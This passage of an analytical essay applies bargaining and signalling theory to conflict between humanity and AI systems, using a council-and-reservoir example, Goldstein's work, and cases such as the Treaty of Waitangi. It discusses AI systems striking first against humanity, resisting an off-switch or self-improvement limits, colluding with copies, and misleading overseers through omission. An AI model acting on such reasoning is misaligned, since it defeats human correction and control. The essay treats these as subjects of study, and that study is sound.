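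This solution fails when each side's military strength is private information. Suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong side beats a weak one nine times in ten, and equally strong sides have even odds. A strong side then expects to win 70 per cent of the time. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a strong side will refuse any arrangement that gives it less than $0.7\times0.8=0.56$ on average. In any procedure that always ends in peace, a weak side can get the same share by acting as if it were strong. Both sides must therefore get at least 0.56 whatever their strength, which adds up to more than the whole prize. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the balance of power is private information. Some risk of war has to remain to discourage weak sides from exaggerating their strength.

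A reliable reading of activations might remove the incentive to bluff, which a shared language doesn't do, because a system would find it hard to misrepresent a belief that others could read directly. Present methods are not good enough for this. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders were right about themes far more often than about details, and a bargainer needs details such as whether the other side puts its chances at 0.3 or 0.8. Reading activations would also reveal only the AI system's beliefs. The council could inspect the reservoir system, but the system would still have to trust what the council said about how much water it was willing to give up.

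### Are people and AI systems likely to misjudge each other?

Goldstein argues that information failures, in which the two sides disagree about their chances, are especially likely between people and AI systems. He means systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can plan around other people's decisions, and are roughly as powerful as humans. If one side were vastly stronger, it would have little reason to bargain.

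Several of his reasons concern how hard it is to measure what an AI system can do. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war. The fighting might be over data and computer networks instead of territory, and there are no past wars of this kind to study. AI systems can also behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations and make decisions much faster than people do.

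These are good reasons to expect uncertainty, but two uncertain sides can still agree. If neither has any idea who would win, both may put their chances at about a half, and the full bargaining range remains. Goldstein recognises this and gives further reasons why the estimates might differ. People and AI systems may analyse evidence differently, and people may be overconfident because they can't imagine an AI system as anything but a docile tool. If people are certain of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, they will concede at most 0.2 of the prize. A system that gives itself a 3-in-10 chance will demand at least 0.24, so there is no deal. Bluffing may also work better than usual, because people have little to check a bluff against.

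Overconfidence looks like the strongest of these reasons, since only one side has to be wrong and people have often made this mistake about each other. The argument from opacity is weaker than it first appears. Goldstein is right that engineers don't write a system's plans into its code and can't easily find them there, but they can run copies of the system through thousands of simulated conflicts and record the activations each time. Russian generals couldn't do this with the Japanese army, and the system can't do it with humanity. The results may still be misleading if the system recognises the simulation.

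Disagreements are also easier to resolve when the two sides weigh the same evidence differently than when one side must keep some of its evidence secret. Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, argues that fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. If they don't, at least one has reasoned imperfectly, and explaining the reasoning may help. For instance, the council's engineers and the reservoir system could compare their rainfall forecasts without either side losing an advantage.

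Goldstein's proposed remedies include better tests of military capabilities, more research into what happens inside AI systems, war games, and systems that analyse data in ways similar to human reasoning. Most of these would improve understanding. Despite his pessimism, he partly supports the hopeful view, because he expects many conflicts to come from mistakes that people could reduce. He adds that a lack of trust in future promises is a separate problem, which can cause war even when both sides are perfectly informed.

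### Agreeing without sharing evidence

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational parties cannot knowingly disagree about a fact if two conditions hold. They must start with the same prior, which is the set of probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence. Their current estimates must also be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on. The two estimates must then be equal, even if neither party knows anything about the other's evidence.

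Suppose that the reservoir faces one of four equally likely weather patterns, and the supply will run short in patterns 1 and 4. The system's instruments show only whether the pattern is in the first pair (1 or 2) or the second (3 or 4). The council's forecaster can tell only whether it is pattern 4. In fact it is pattern 1. The system puts the chance of a shortage at 1/2 and the council puts it at 1/3. They take turns announcing their estimates:

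| Announcement | What it reveals | System's estimate afterwards | Council's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| System: 1/2 | Nothing, because the system would say 1/2 in any pattern | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Council: 1/3 | It isn't pattern 4, which the system already knew | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| System: 1/2 again | It isn't pattern 3, or the system would now say 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The council changed its mind when the system said the same thing a second time. This worked only because the council knew what the system would have said in pattern 3. Aaronson notes in *The Complexity of Agreement* that messages are useless if the parties don't know how each other's knowledge depends on the state of the world. This is hard to learn about an unfamiliar AI system. Better translation could supply some of this knowledge by showing people what the system would have estimated from different evidence.

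Aaronson wanted to know whether real disagreements persist because reaching agreement would take too long. He proved that two parties with the same prior need at most

$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

messages to bring their estimates within $\varepsilon$ of each other with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number doesn't depend on how much they know. As long as they are likely to differ by more than $\varepsilon$, each message tends to move the listener's estimate by about that much. Estimates have to stay between 0 and 1, so such large moves can't go on for long.

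If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 1/4, the limit is 64 messages. A gap of 1/4 is also the most that A and B could tolerate if war would destroy a fifth of the prize. So if they had the same prior and honestly discussed who would win, they would have at least a three-in-four chance of being close enough for a deal after 64 messages. But each would have reason to exaggerate, whereas Aumann and Aaronson both assume honesty.

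Even honest people don't talk like this. If Alice puts the chance of some event at 90 per cent and Bob puts it at 5 per cent, Alice should expect Bob's estimate to rise to 90 per cent, on average, once she tells him hers. Few people expect this when they start an argument. The calculations are also too long for anyone to carry out. Aaronson describes a method for parties with limited computing power, but its running time is exponential in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$, a quantity that exceeds 260,000 when $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are both a quarter.

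Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a different tossed coin and want to know whether the two match. Both put the probability at 1/2, so they agree at once and learn nothing, although together they have the answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a condition under which agreement does bring accuracy. Roughly, each side's evidence must add less the more the other already knows. The coins fail this condition because each one helps only someone who knows the other. A similar problem arises when the parties discuss only what to do. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents who tell each other which action they expect to be best until they agree. The value of the agreed action can fall exponentially as the problem requires more communication.

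A common prior is the hardest assumption to defend for people and machines. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) states Aumann's theorem for a prior that is shared and correct. Two people might trace their different priors to different upbringings, and Aaronson asks why either should then trust their own prior over the other's. A human and an AI system have no shared childhood that could have given them a common prior, although a system trained on human writing may have learned many human expectations.

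Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops this assumption. He considers a person and an AI system that start with different priors and want to agree about the value of some quantity, such as how well a plan would achieve an objective. They exchange estimates, and each surprising message rules out some possibilities for the listener. Eventually, their beliefs become consistent with a single prior, and from then on they can proceed much as Aaronson's parties do. The number of messages is at most of the order of

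$$D+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

where $D$ is the number of possible states of the task. A task with 30 independent yes-or-no features has over a billion states. With different priors, then, the limit depends on how complicated the world is, which it didn't before.

Nayebi considers this impractical for large tasks and finds that limited computing power and noisy messages make the problem exponentially worse. But the limit describes a method that always works, and some conversations may need far fewer messages. The minimum amount of communication he proves necessary is much smaller, and it grows with the number of tasks and the square of the number of participants but not with $D$. He also assumes that everyone wants to cooperate.

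None of these results covers conflicts of goals. The reservoir system and the council could follow Aumann's rules perfectly and still be in conflict over the farms. In Nayebi's setting, the parties can agree on how well a plan serves human preferences even if carrying it out is not one of the system's goals.

### Corrected beliefs and translated trade

Research on people offers some direct evidence that correcting beliefs can reduce hostility. In a 2022 *PNAS* paper, Joseph Mernyk and colleagues found that American Democrats and Republicans greatly overestimated how many of their opponents supported political violence. In experiments, participants who were told the real figures then expressed less support for violence by their own side than participants who were not.

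This fits premise 1, because part of the hostility came from a mistake about what the other side wanted. But the researchers measured what people said in surveys, and most people who express support for violence never commit any. The correction also worked because the truth was reassuring. If people learned that an AI system was more opposed to them than they had thought, they might become more hostile, perhaps rightly. The researchers could also find out what the opponents thought by asking them, but an AI system's answers about itself would be weaker evidence.

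Machine translation has helped people who weren't in conflict. In a 2019 study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu examined eBay's introduction of automatic translation for buyers in Spanish-speaking Latin America. They compared American sellers' exports to those countries with exports elsewhere, before and after the change, and found that translation had increased trade. The translations didn't have to be perfect, since a buyer who wants a camera lens can often recognise it from the picture and a roughly correct description.

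The language barrier was preventing sales that both buyers and sellers wanted. Where people and AI systems also want compatible things but can't understand each other, even a mediocre translator could be valuable. But the study measured sales, not conflict, and both parties were people who already knew what the products, such as camera lenses, were for. Buyers could also open the parcel and check that the right item was inside.

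## Which conflicts remain when both sides understand each other fully?

Two sides that know all of each other's beliefs, goals and numbers, so that neither misjudges the odds or gains by bluffing, may still fight because of a commitment problem. This happens when a deal that both prefer to fighting fails because one of them can't be trusted to keep it later. A buyer who receives the wrong lens can ask eBay for a refund, but two armies have no such authority above them, so either can break a deal once it would gain by doing so.

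### A promise about next year

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that a large, rapid shift in power can lead to conflict even when both sides understand each other fully. Suppose A and B must divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. If they fight this year, the winner takes both prizes, but the war destroys a fifth of their value. A would win with probability 0.8 this year but only 0.1 next year, because B is growing stronger.

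Fighting now is worth $0.8\times2\times0.8=1.28$ to A. If A keeps the peace, the most B can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. Next year, fighting would be worth only $0.1\times0.8=0.08$ to A. If B can make a final offer at that point, it will offer 0.08 and keep the rest. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.08 to A, less than the 1.28 from fighting now, so A attacks.

Both sides lose by fighting. If a court could enforce a split of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B in each year, A would get 1.4 in total instead of 1.28, and B would get 0.6 instead of the 0.32 it expects from war. Without a court, A attacks because it understands B's position perfectly and knows that B could get 0.92 next year by breaking the agreement.

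The figure of 1.08 depends on B making the final offer. Powell uses a more generous test, based on the most B could credibly promise A. B could get $0.9\times0.8=0.72$ by fighting next year, so A can't believe any promise that leaves B with less, and the most B can credibly promise is 0.28. Peace would then be worth up to 1.28 to A, exactly as much as war. If A's chance of winning next year were 0.05 instead of 0.1, B could credibly promise at most 0.24, and A would fight no matter who made the offers.

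If neither side minds waiting, Powell's general condition for war is

$$M_B(2)-M_B(1)>V-\left[M_A(1)+M_B(1)\right]$$

$M$ is what a side can expect if it fights in a given year, and $V$ is the value of everything still to be divided. The left-hand side is B's gain in power from a year of peace, and the right-hand side is what a war now would destroy. In the example both are 0.4, so the generous test gives a tie.

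A smaller shift is enough to cause a war when the two sides will be dividing prizes for longer. If they will divide one every year for ever, and care about later years almost as much as this one, A will fight whenever its chance of winning is about to drop by more than $d/(1-d)$, where $d$ is the share of the prize that war destroys. This threshold is 0.25 when war destroys a fifth. It is the same as the limit on how far apart the two sides' estimates could be without ruling out a deal.

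Powell finds a similar problem in surprise attacks. Suppose whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.65. Each side can then expect $0.65\times0.8=0.52$ of a single prize by attacking, and no division gives both that much. Both would be better off if neither attacked, but a side that waits gives the other the chance to strike first.

He also argues that a prize nobody can divide is not a separate cause of war. If two equally strong peoples learn through the Babel fish that they claim the same planet, they could toss a coin for it. Each would expect 0.5 of the planet's value from the toss, but only 0.4 from a war that destroyed a fifth of the planet. However, the loser of the toss could still go to war.

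### When learning more brings war closer

Powell thinks misjudgement explains some wars poorly. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Uncertainty may explain how a long war starts, but after several years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do and how determined it is.

His other main case is Britain's path to war with Germany. In the 1930s British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted, and they made concessions they hoped would satisfy him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became more confident that they knew his aims and less willing to accommodate them. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's demand for land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

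Germany may still have doubted that Britain would fight for Poland, so misjudgement on the German side could have contributed to the war. Powell replies that such doubts can hardly explain why Germany planned to invade Britain in the summer of 1940. If he is right, Britain might have fought earlier had it fully understood Hitler's intentions in 1936.

Even a successful peace can be too expensive to keep. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. He seems to have believed that deterrence would work, but a country that must pay for it every year may prefer one war that could remove the threat.

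### Growing capabilities and off-switches

Goldstein expects AI systems to be the rising side in any conflict with humanity. Models have improved predictably as developers trained them with more data and computing power, and have sometimes gained abilities suddenly. Systems that help build their successors could speed up this progress. Humanity would then be in A's position, with a reason to attack while it could still win, and AI systems that foresaw this would have a reason to strike first.

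He cites historical cases of the same reasoning, such as Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Some scholars think Germany also went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from growing stronger. If so, German leaders misjudged Russia's resolve that July but understood its railways and army reforms well enough to fear them.

If a more capable reservoir system does what the council wants, it makes the council stronger. Goldstein shows how a growing system could make a bargain fail, but because he assumes a conflict of goals, he doesn't show how likely people are to build a system they need to bargain with.

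Some bargains shift power from one side to the other. In 1967, whoever controlled the Golan Heights would have had a large advantage in any later war, which made the territory hard to bargain over. Goldstein argues that an off-switch is similar, because a system that accepts one becomes weaker. The council might ask the reservoir system to accept a switch and promise to use it only in an emergency. Once the switch is in place, the council could use it to win any argument about the gates. Even if the system could read every councillor's mind and found them all sincere, voters might elect a different council next year that doesn't keep the promise.

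Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over a right to self-improvement either, since even limited self-improvement brings a limited shift in power. But small shifts often don't lead to war. In a later model by Fearon, which Powell discusses, two fully informed sides bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. They never fight as long as a small concession changes the odds of victory only slightly. Powell calculates that, when war destroys a fixed share $d$ of the benefits, the odds must jump by at least $d/(1-d)$ to make fighting certain. People and an AI system might therefore be able to negotiate over improvement in small steps. An off-switch is harder to divide, although the council could begin with one that shuts down a single gate.

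Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and stopping AI systems from improving other AI systems. He also suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they can trade with people, since a rising power that profits from the existing arrangement has less reason to overturn it. These remedies change what each side can do or stands to gain, which explanation alone would not do.

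### Knowing where to stop

Two sides that are already at war can still limit it, for example by sparing cities. Goldstein represents this choice with a simple game. The table gives one side's payoff, and the other side faces the same choice:

| | The other side wages total war | The other side limits the war |
|---|---|---|
| Wage total war | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Limit the war | 0 | 0.4 |

If $q$ is the probability that the other side holds back, holding back is worth $0.4q$ and waging total war is worth $0.1(1-q)+0.3q$, so holding back is better only when $q$ is above one half. If each side expects total war, and knows that the other expects it too, both will wage total war even though each would prefer a limited one.

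The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people solve such problems with focal points, choices that stand out so clearly that everyone expects everyone else to make them. Players who win a prize if they all silently pick the same positive whole number tend to pick 1. In war, a river, a coastline, or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons can work the same way. During the Korean War, for example, neither China nor the United States tried to conquer the other's territory.

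Schelling thought that a limit works best when it applies to both sides, so that each can answer a violation in kind. Goldstein claims that people and AI systems may lack such limits. AI systems might have no civilians, cities or territory that people could agree to spare in exchange for their own. Biological weapons would be useless against AI systems, and an attack on their data centres could kill people living nearby.

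Goldstein calls this a commitment problem, but unlike in the power shift, neither side gains by breaking a limit that it expects the other to keep, since 0.4 is more than 0.3. If the two sides can talk, they can agree on a limit instead of waiting for one to stand out. Talking might not be enough, because a side planning total war also gains if the other holds back, so it would promise restraint too. Reliable knowledge of its plans would help, so better understanding could limit this conflict. Goldstein takes up the physicist Leo Szilard's old proposal to publish "price lists", which in this case might match each human city to a particular group of computers.

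Translation can't give each side something to lose, though. If an AI system has copies elsewhere and so loses nothing when a data centre is destroyed, it has little reason to spare a city in exchange for a data centre. Goldstein proposes giving AI systems something comparable to lose, perhaps a territory of their own, such as Antarctica.

### When one side is vastly stronger

Bargaining models are much less useful when one side can win easily. Goldstein accepts this and compares the situation to people stepping on anthills. Suppose that a system would win a war with probability 0.99 and that war would destroy only a hundredth of the prize. The system can expect about 0.98 of the prize from fighting, so the bargaining range for its share runs from about 0.98 to just above 0.99. Humanity would get less than 2 per cent in any settlement that the system preferred to war. In the model, both sides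 would still do better with a deal than with war, but for humanity the deal is nearly as bad as defeat, and a slightly impatient system might not bother to negotiate.

Goldstein thinks the range of roughly human-level power is wide. But his reasons for expecting a power shift also suggest that AI systems could pass through this range quickly. If so, bargaining would matter mainly during a short period when humanity could still harm their interests, which is also when the fear of being too late would be strongest.

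A much weaker party can benefit from understanding a stronger one if the stronger one cares about it or needs something from it. Otherwise, understanding only helps the weaker party predict what will happen to it.

### Do similar peoples fight less?

In *War and Relatedness*, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2013) found that closely related peoples fought each other more often than distantly related ones, the opposite of what we would expect if strangeness were the main cause of war. They studied conflicts from 1816 to 2001 among more than 13,000 pairs of countries. They measured relatedness by differences in genes that change at random over time, which indicate how long ago two populations shared ancestors.

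In the study, about 5.6 per cent of the country pairs had ever been in a militarized conflict. After accounting for distance, shared borders, colonial history and other geographical factors, a one-standard-deviation increase in genetic distance reduced the probability of conflict by 23.84 per cent of its average, or a little over one percentage point. Without those adjustments the reduction was 68.81 per cent, so much of the raw pattern arose because related peoples often live near each other. But the adjusted effect was even larger within Europe, where geography does less to keep countries apart.

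Spolaore and Wacziarg give the example of two people in a room with a chicken sandwich and a ham sandwich. If they have similar tastes, they are more likely to want the same sandwich and fight over it. But similar tastes make them less likely to fight over a television's remote control, because they can both watch the television. Countries have mostly fought over things like land, which only one of them can have. In a simple version of their model, two countries fight only if both prefer the kind of prize in dispute. The probability of war is then 1/2 if their preferences are always identical and 1/4 if their preferences are unrelated. The published version of *War and Relatedness* (Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2016) adds that rulers have more reason to conquer people like their own, because the conquered people will disagree less with them about how to govern.

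The researchers measured ancestry, not whether governments understood each other, so the study tests comprehension only indirectly. Related peoples may understand each other better and avoid some wars as a result, but still fight more often because they have so many more things to fight over. Similarity of language is a closer substitute for comprehension, and it made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for genetic distance. But two governments that speak related languages don't necessarily know each other's plans. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that familiarity is enough to prevent war.

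It also raises a difficulty for Goldstein's proposal to make AI systems more like people. Systems that value territory as we do would have a new reason to want ours, even if systems that reason as we do might be easier to predict and systems with territory might respect borders. Similarity would help more at the reservoir, where the council and the system must share a single policy on how much risk to take, and similar attitudes to risk would make it easier to agree on one.

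### Programs that read each other

The best reply is that A did not fully understand B in the power-shift example. A knew B's goals and future options, but it could not inspect whatever would make B's decision next year. If A could look inside B and see that B would keep its word even when breaking it would benefit B, the promise would be credible. On this view, deep enough transparency prevents even commitment problems.

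Game theorists have analyzed a version of this question for computer programs, using the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in this game. If one player commits to cooperating, the other will defect to get 4 instead of 3.

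In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz let each player submit a program that could read the other's code before choosing. Suppose that both players submit this one:

1. Compare the other program's text with this program's own text.
2. If they are identical, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

Each program finds that the other's text matches its own, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player secretly rewrites its program to defect, the texts no longer match, so the other program defects too and the cheater gets 1 instead of 3. Neither player can gain by changing its program alone, which makes the pair a program equilibrium. The players don't need a court or a second round to punish cheating.

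*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes such early constructions as brittle because they need an exact match. An extra space would make two programs defect even if both were written to cooperate. A program can instead be written to cooperate if it can prove that the other will. Each program's cooperation then depends on a proof about the other, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this circularity. If a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both programs cooperate". If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this if-then claim from the programs' code, so it can also prove that both cooperate. The programs therefore do cooperate, even if their code is quite different.

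In the power-shift case, only B has to make a promise. B could publish a program that gives A 0.7 in both years and cannot do anything else. A would read the program and call off the attack.

Transparency can still be risky for the side being read. In the last section's example, A would take 0.9 of the prize if it knew B was less determined. *Policy-Conditioned Policies* reports that DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) addressed this kind of problem with conditional disclosure, in which a program reveals information only if the other program has committed to using it acceptably.

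The same example shows how this could help. Without disclosure, A's best demand gave it 0.65 on average. Suppose A instead submits a program that reads how determined B is, then demands 0.6 if B is determined and 0.75 if B is less determined. B's program checks these terms before revealing anything. A now gets 0.675 on average, a less determined B keeps 0.25 instead of 0.1, and a determined B keeps 0.4 as before. Nobody is worse off and there is no war. But this works only if B's program can't misreport how determined B is.

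### Who can be read

People can't submit themselves as programs, so at best only an AI system could prove its promises in this way. This would help with the power shift, where the rising side has to make the promise, but not with the off-switch, where the system has to trust people. People would need older methods, such as laws that are hard to repeal or property they forfeit if they break their word.

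Two AI systems could use the method more easily than a person and an AI system, especially if they were copies of each other. That might help them avoid conflict with each other or act together against people. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with different designs to make such cooperation harder.

Readable commitments can also make threats more credible. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces conditional commitment back at least to Schelling, who in 1956 discussed how a bargainer could gain by binding himself irreversibly to a threat. If A and B each publish a program that fights unless it gets 0.7 of the prize, both can see that they will fight, but neither can prevent it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies* cites experiments in which language models that could inspect each other's programs sometimes cooperated and sometimes deceived each other.

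Each side must also verify which program is running, because a program equilibrium depends on the program a player reads being the one that will act. *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments* (2013) excludes signals about a player's chosen action from its model because they already commit the player to that action before it is performed. B could show A an honest program and run another, or run the honest one this year and replace it once B was strong enough. A system that improves itself may change the part that made its promise believable.

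*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* adds that sharing source code may be impractical, and for neural networks it would also reveal little. Anyone can see what a three-line program will do, but the council could obtain every weight in the reservoir system, confirm daily that none had changed, and still not know whether the system would keep its promise to the farms in a drought.

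## How can an accurate translation hide different goals?

If the council asks the reservoir system whether it will keep its promise to the farms, the answer might mislead the council even if a translator renders every sentence correctly. The council and the system may mean different things by the same word, the system may choose what to leave out, or the translator may have learned to say what the council expects to hear.

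### One word, two concepts

Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of Disagreement*, distinguish divergence from misalignment. Divergence is the distance between two parties' judgements about the same thing. If Galileo gave a probability of 0.95 to the claim $S$ that the sun is at the centre of the universe, and Pope Urban VIII gave it 0.05, their divergence would be

$$|P_G(S)-P_U(S)|=|0.95-0.05|=0.9$$

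"Misalignment" here means that the parties represent the thing they are judging differently. For example, they may group objects differently or have different beliefs about what causes what. AI researchers more often use the word for a system with the wrong goals, so "concept mismatch" is a clearer name.

Two parties can have very different concepts and still make the same judgements. Early sun-centred and earth-centred models of the universe predicted nearly the same positions for the planets in the sky. Anyone who asked Galileo and the pope only about the dates of eclipses would have concluded that they agreed about astronomy.

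Many other observations wouldn't have exposed the difference either. For example, stars look the same size all year, as both groups of astronomers expected. Earth-centred astronomers thought the Earth always stayed the same distance from the stars, and sun-centred astronomers thought the stars were too far away for the Earth's movement to make a visible difference. The phases of Venus were more useful because the two models predicted different ones.

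The council could have the same problem with the reservoir system. Suppose they again agree to "keep the supply safe". The council thinks the supply is safe when the town and the farms get all the water they need, which is 5 per cent of the reservoir's capacity each week. The system treats the supply as safe when the reservoir is at least 40 per cent full, and it delivers whatever people need as long as the level stays there. In this table, every figure is a percentage of capacity:

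| Week | Level at the start | Inflow | Release the council expects | Release the system makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 80 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Normal | 75 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Dry | 60 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Drought | 42 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Drought, a week later | 40 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The council could watch the system for ten years of ordinary weeks without learning which meaning it uses, because both meanings lead to the same releases in those weeks. If the council first thought there was a 1-in-5 chance that the system was protecting the water level, its estimate should be the same at the end. A single week that began at 42 per cent with no rain would show which meaning the system uses. The council could ask the system to plan for an invented week like that, but the system might behave differently in a real one.

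Psychologists usually measure concept mismatch by asking each party how similar things are and comparing the answers. The council could try this with three imaginary days. On Monday the reservoir is 90 per cent full and the farms get their water. On Tuesday it is 35 per cent full and the farms get their water. On Wednesday it is 90 per cent full and the farms get nothing. If asked which two days are most alike in safety, the council would pick Monday and Tuesday, and the system would pick Monday and Wednesday.

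Some differences of this kind don't matter. One person's experience of red might be like another's experience of green, but Oktar and colleagues see no practical problem if both people find red more similar to purple than to green. The mismatch at the reservoir matters because it changes who gets water.

An underlying difference in belief can also defeat the usual remedy for disagreement, which is to give both sides the same facts. Suppose two people each think a claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true. One believes a certain newspaper is right 80 per cent of the time, and the other believes it is right only 20 per cent of the time. When the newspaper supports the claim, their estimates move to 80 and 20 per cent. A second, independent report in the same newspaper moves them to 94 and 6 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly from what they believe about the newspaper, and more such reports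 would only push them further apart. Oktar and colleagues suggest looking for evidence about the underlying difference, which here is the newspaper's reliability.

The table doesn't show whether the council and the system want different things. The shared word "safe" hid a difference in goals only if the system would keep protecting the water level after the council explained what it meant by the word.

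### The Treaty of Waitangi

In 1840 the British Crown and many Māori rangatira (chiefs) signed a treaty that exists in two languages. As more British people moved to New Zealand and a private company planned a settlement there, Britain had sent Captain William Hobson to get Māori consent to some form of British government. The British drafted the treaty in English, and the missionary Henry Williams translated it into Māori.

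Hobson and between 43 and 46 rangatira signed the Māori text at Waitangi on 6 February. According to the Waitangi Tribunal's *Signing of te Tiriti*, over 500 Māori had signed by the end of the year, but only 39 rangatira signed a sheet with the English text. (The Tribunal is the body that New Zealand law charges with deciding what the treaty means when it inquires into Māori claims.) The two texts differ most in the first two articles:

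| | English text | Māori text |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | The chiefs cede "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty" to the Queen | The chiefs give the Queen *kawanatanga*, or complete government, over their land |
| Article 2 | Māori keep possession of their lands, forests and fisheries, and only the Crown may buy land from them | The chiefs keep *tino rangatiratanga*, or unqualified chieftainship, over their lands, villages and treasures, and agree to sell land to the Queen at agreed prices |
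| Article 3 | Māori receive the Queen's protection and the rights of British subjects | Māori receive the Queen's protection and the same rights and duties as the people of England |

Māori had no exact equivalent of "sovereignty" for Williams to use, because chiefs had authority over their own areas but nobody ruled the whole country. He used *kawanatanga*, an adaptation of the English word "governance". Māori readers knew it from the New Testament, in passages about people like Pontius Pilate, and they called the governor of New South Wales "Kawana". In notes that accompany the Waitangi Tribunal's *Translation of the te reo Māori text*, the scholar Hugh Kawharu writes that the signatories could not have understood *kawanatanga* as sovereignty, because nothing in their experience or culture would have suggested it. He adds that a chief would have understood the promise of chieftainship to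 mean that he was keeping complete control according to Māori custom.

In the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi (Waitangi Tribunal, *English text*), the chiefs declare that they had been "made fully to understand" its provisions. Most signatories had agreed to a different text, so this declaration is poor evidence of what they understood.

The Waitangi Tribunal's *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014) reports that Britain intended to acquire the power to make and enforce law over everyone in New Zealand but didn't explain this to the first rangatira (Māori chiefs) who signed. Hobson and his agents told them that the governor would control British subjects and so protect Māori. The rangatira asked for assurances that the governor would be their equal, and they signed on that basis. They expected to negotiate case by case wherever the two populations mixed.

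The difference soon mattered. In May 1840, the Crown took steps to declare sovereignty over New Zealand, according to the Waitangi Tribunal's *Tribunal hands over part 1 of Tino Rangatiratanga me te Kāwanatanga*. The encyclopedia article *Treaty of Waitangi* attributes disagreements in the following decades to the differences between the texts, and lists those disagreements among the causes of the New Zealand Wars of 1845 to 1872.

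Not everyone accepts that the rangatira misunderstood. The NZ Herald points out that the Tribunal itself had said in earlier reports that Māori ceded sovereignty, and the historian Paul Moon accused the 2014 report of getting basic history wrong. In *Chiefs understood that ceding sovereignty meant British rule*, the campaign group Hobson's Pledge cites speeches that chiefs made on the day before the signing and at a conference in 1860. In one, Te Kemara told Hobson that he was not pleased with him. The speeches show that some chiefs feared losing authority to a governor, but not that those who signed had agreed to lose it. Those chiefs may have signed because the assurances satisfied them.

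The mistranslation helps explain how the two sides could sign without settling who would have the final say. If the Māori text had made clear that the Queen's law would override the chiefs, many of them would probably have refused or asked for different terms. But a clear translation wouldn't have made Britain content to govern only its own subjects, or made the chiefs willing to give up their authority.

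Williams may also have chosen weaker words for authority deliberately. He knew stronger ones, because he had earlier translated a declaration of independence in which chiefs claimed exclusive *rangatiratanga*, *kingitanga* and *mana* over their territories. According to NZHistory, the New Zealand government's history website, he believed British rule would be best for Māori and may have chosen words that would win their agreement. If so, the mistranslation resulted partly from the conflict of interests. Others blame haste and amateur drafting.

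Anyone can now read detailed comparisons of the two texts, but nearly two centuries after the signing, people still disagree about who should have authority over what. In December 2025, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Tribunal Crown governance denied Te Raki Māori authority guaranteed by Te Tiriti* (2025), the Tribunal recommended a law requiring local authorities to make partnership agreements with Māori. The government doesn't have to follow the recommendation.

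### A speaker who chooses what to say

NZHistory suggests that what people said at Waitangi may have mattered more than the written texts. A speaker can mislead by stressing one purpose and leaving out another, and a translator who translates the speaker accurately will pass on the omission.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a speaker whose goals differ slightly from the listener's can't credibly share everything it knows. This is true even if both know the language perfectly and each knows exactly what the other wants. In the best-known version of their model, the speaker learns a number $m$, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener hears a message about $m$ and chooses an action $y$. Their losses are

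$$\text{listener: }(y-m)^2\qquad\text{speaker: }(y-m-b)^2$$

The listener wants $y$ to equal $m$, while the speaker wants $y$ to exceed $m$ by an amount $b$, called the bias. In the reservoir example, $m$ could be how dry the summer will be and $y$ how strictly the council limits water use. If $b=1/20$, the system wants slightly stricter limits than the council would choose.

Suppose the system reports an exact number and the council believes it. When $m$ is 0.50, the system gets the limits it wants by reporting 0.55. A council that knows this will subtract 0.05 from every report, which gives the system a reason to report 0.60. However much the council subtracts, the system has a reason to add a little more, so exact reports can't be trusted.

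Vague reports can be credible. If the system can report only a few broad categories, exaggerating means choosing the next category, and the council might then set limits stricter than even the system wants. Crawford and Sobel proved that, in equilibrium, the speaker in effect reports only which of several intervals $m$ lies in. The listener then chooses the midpoint of that interval.

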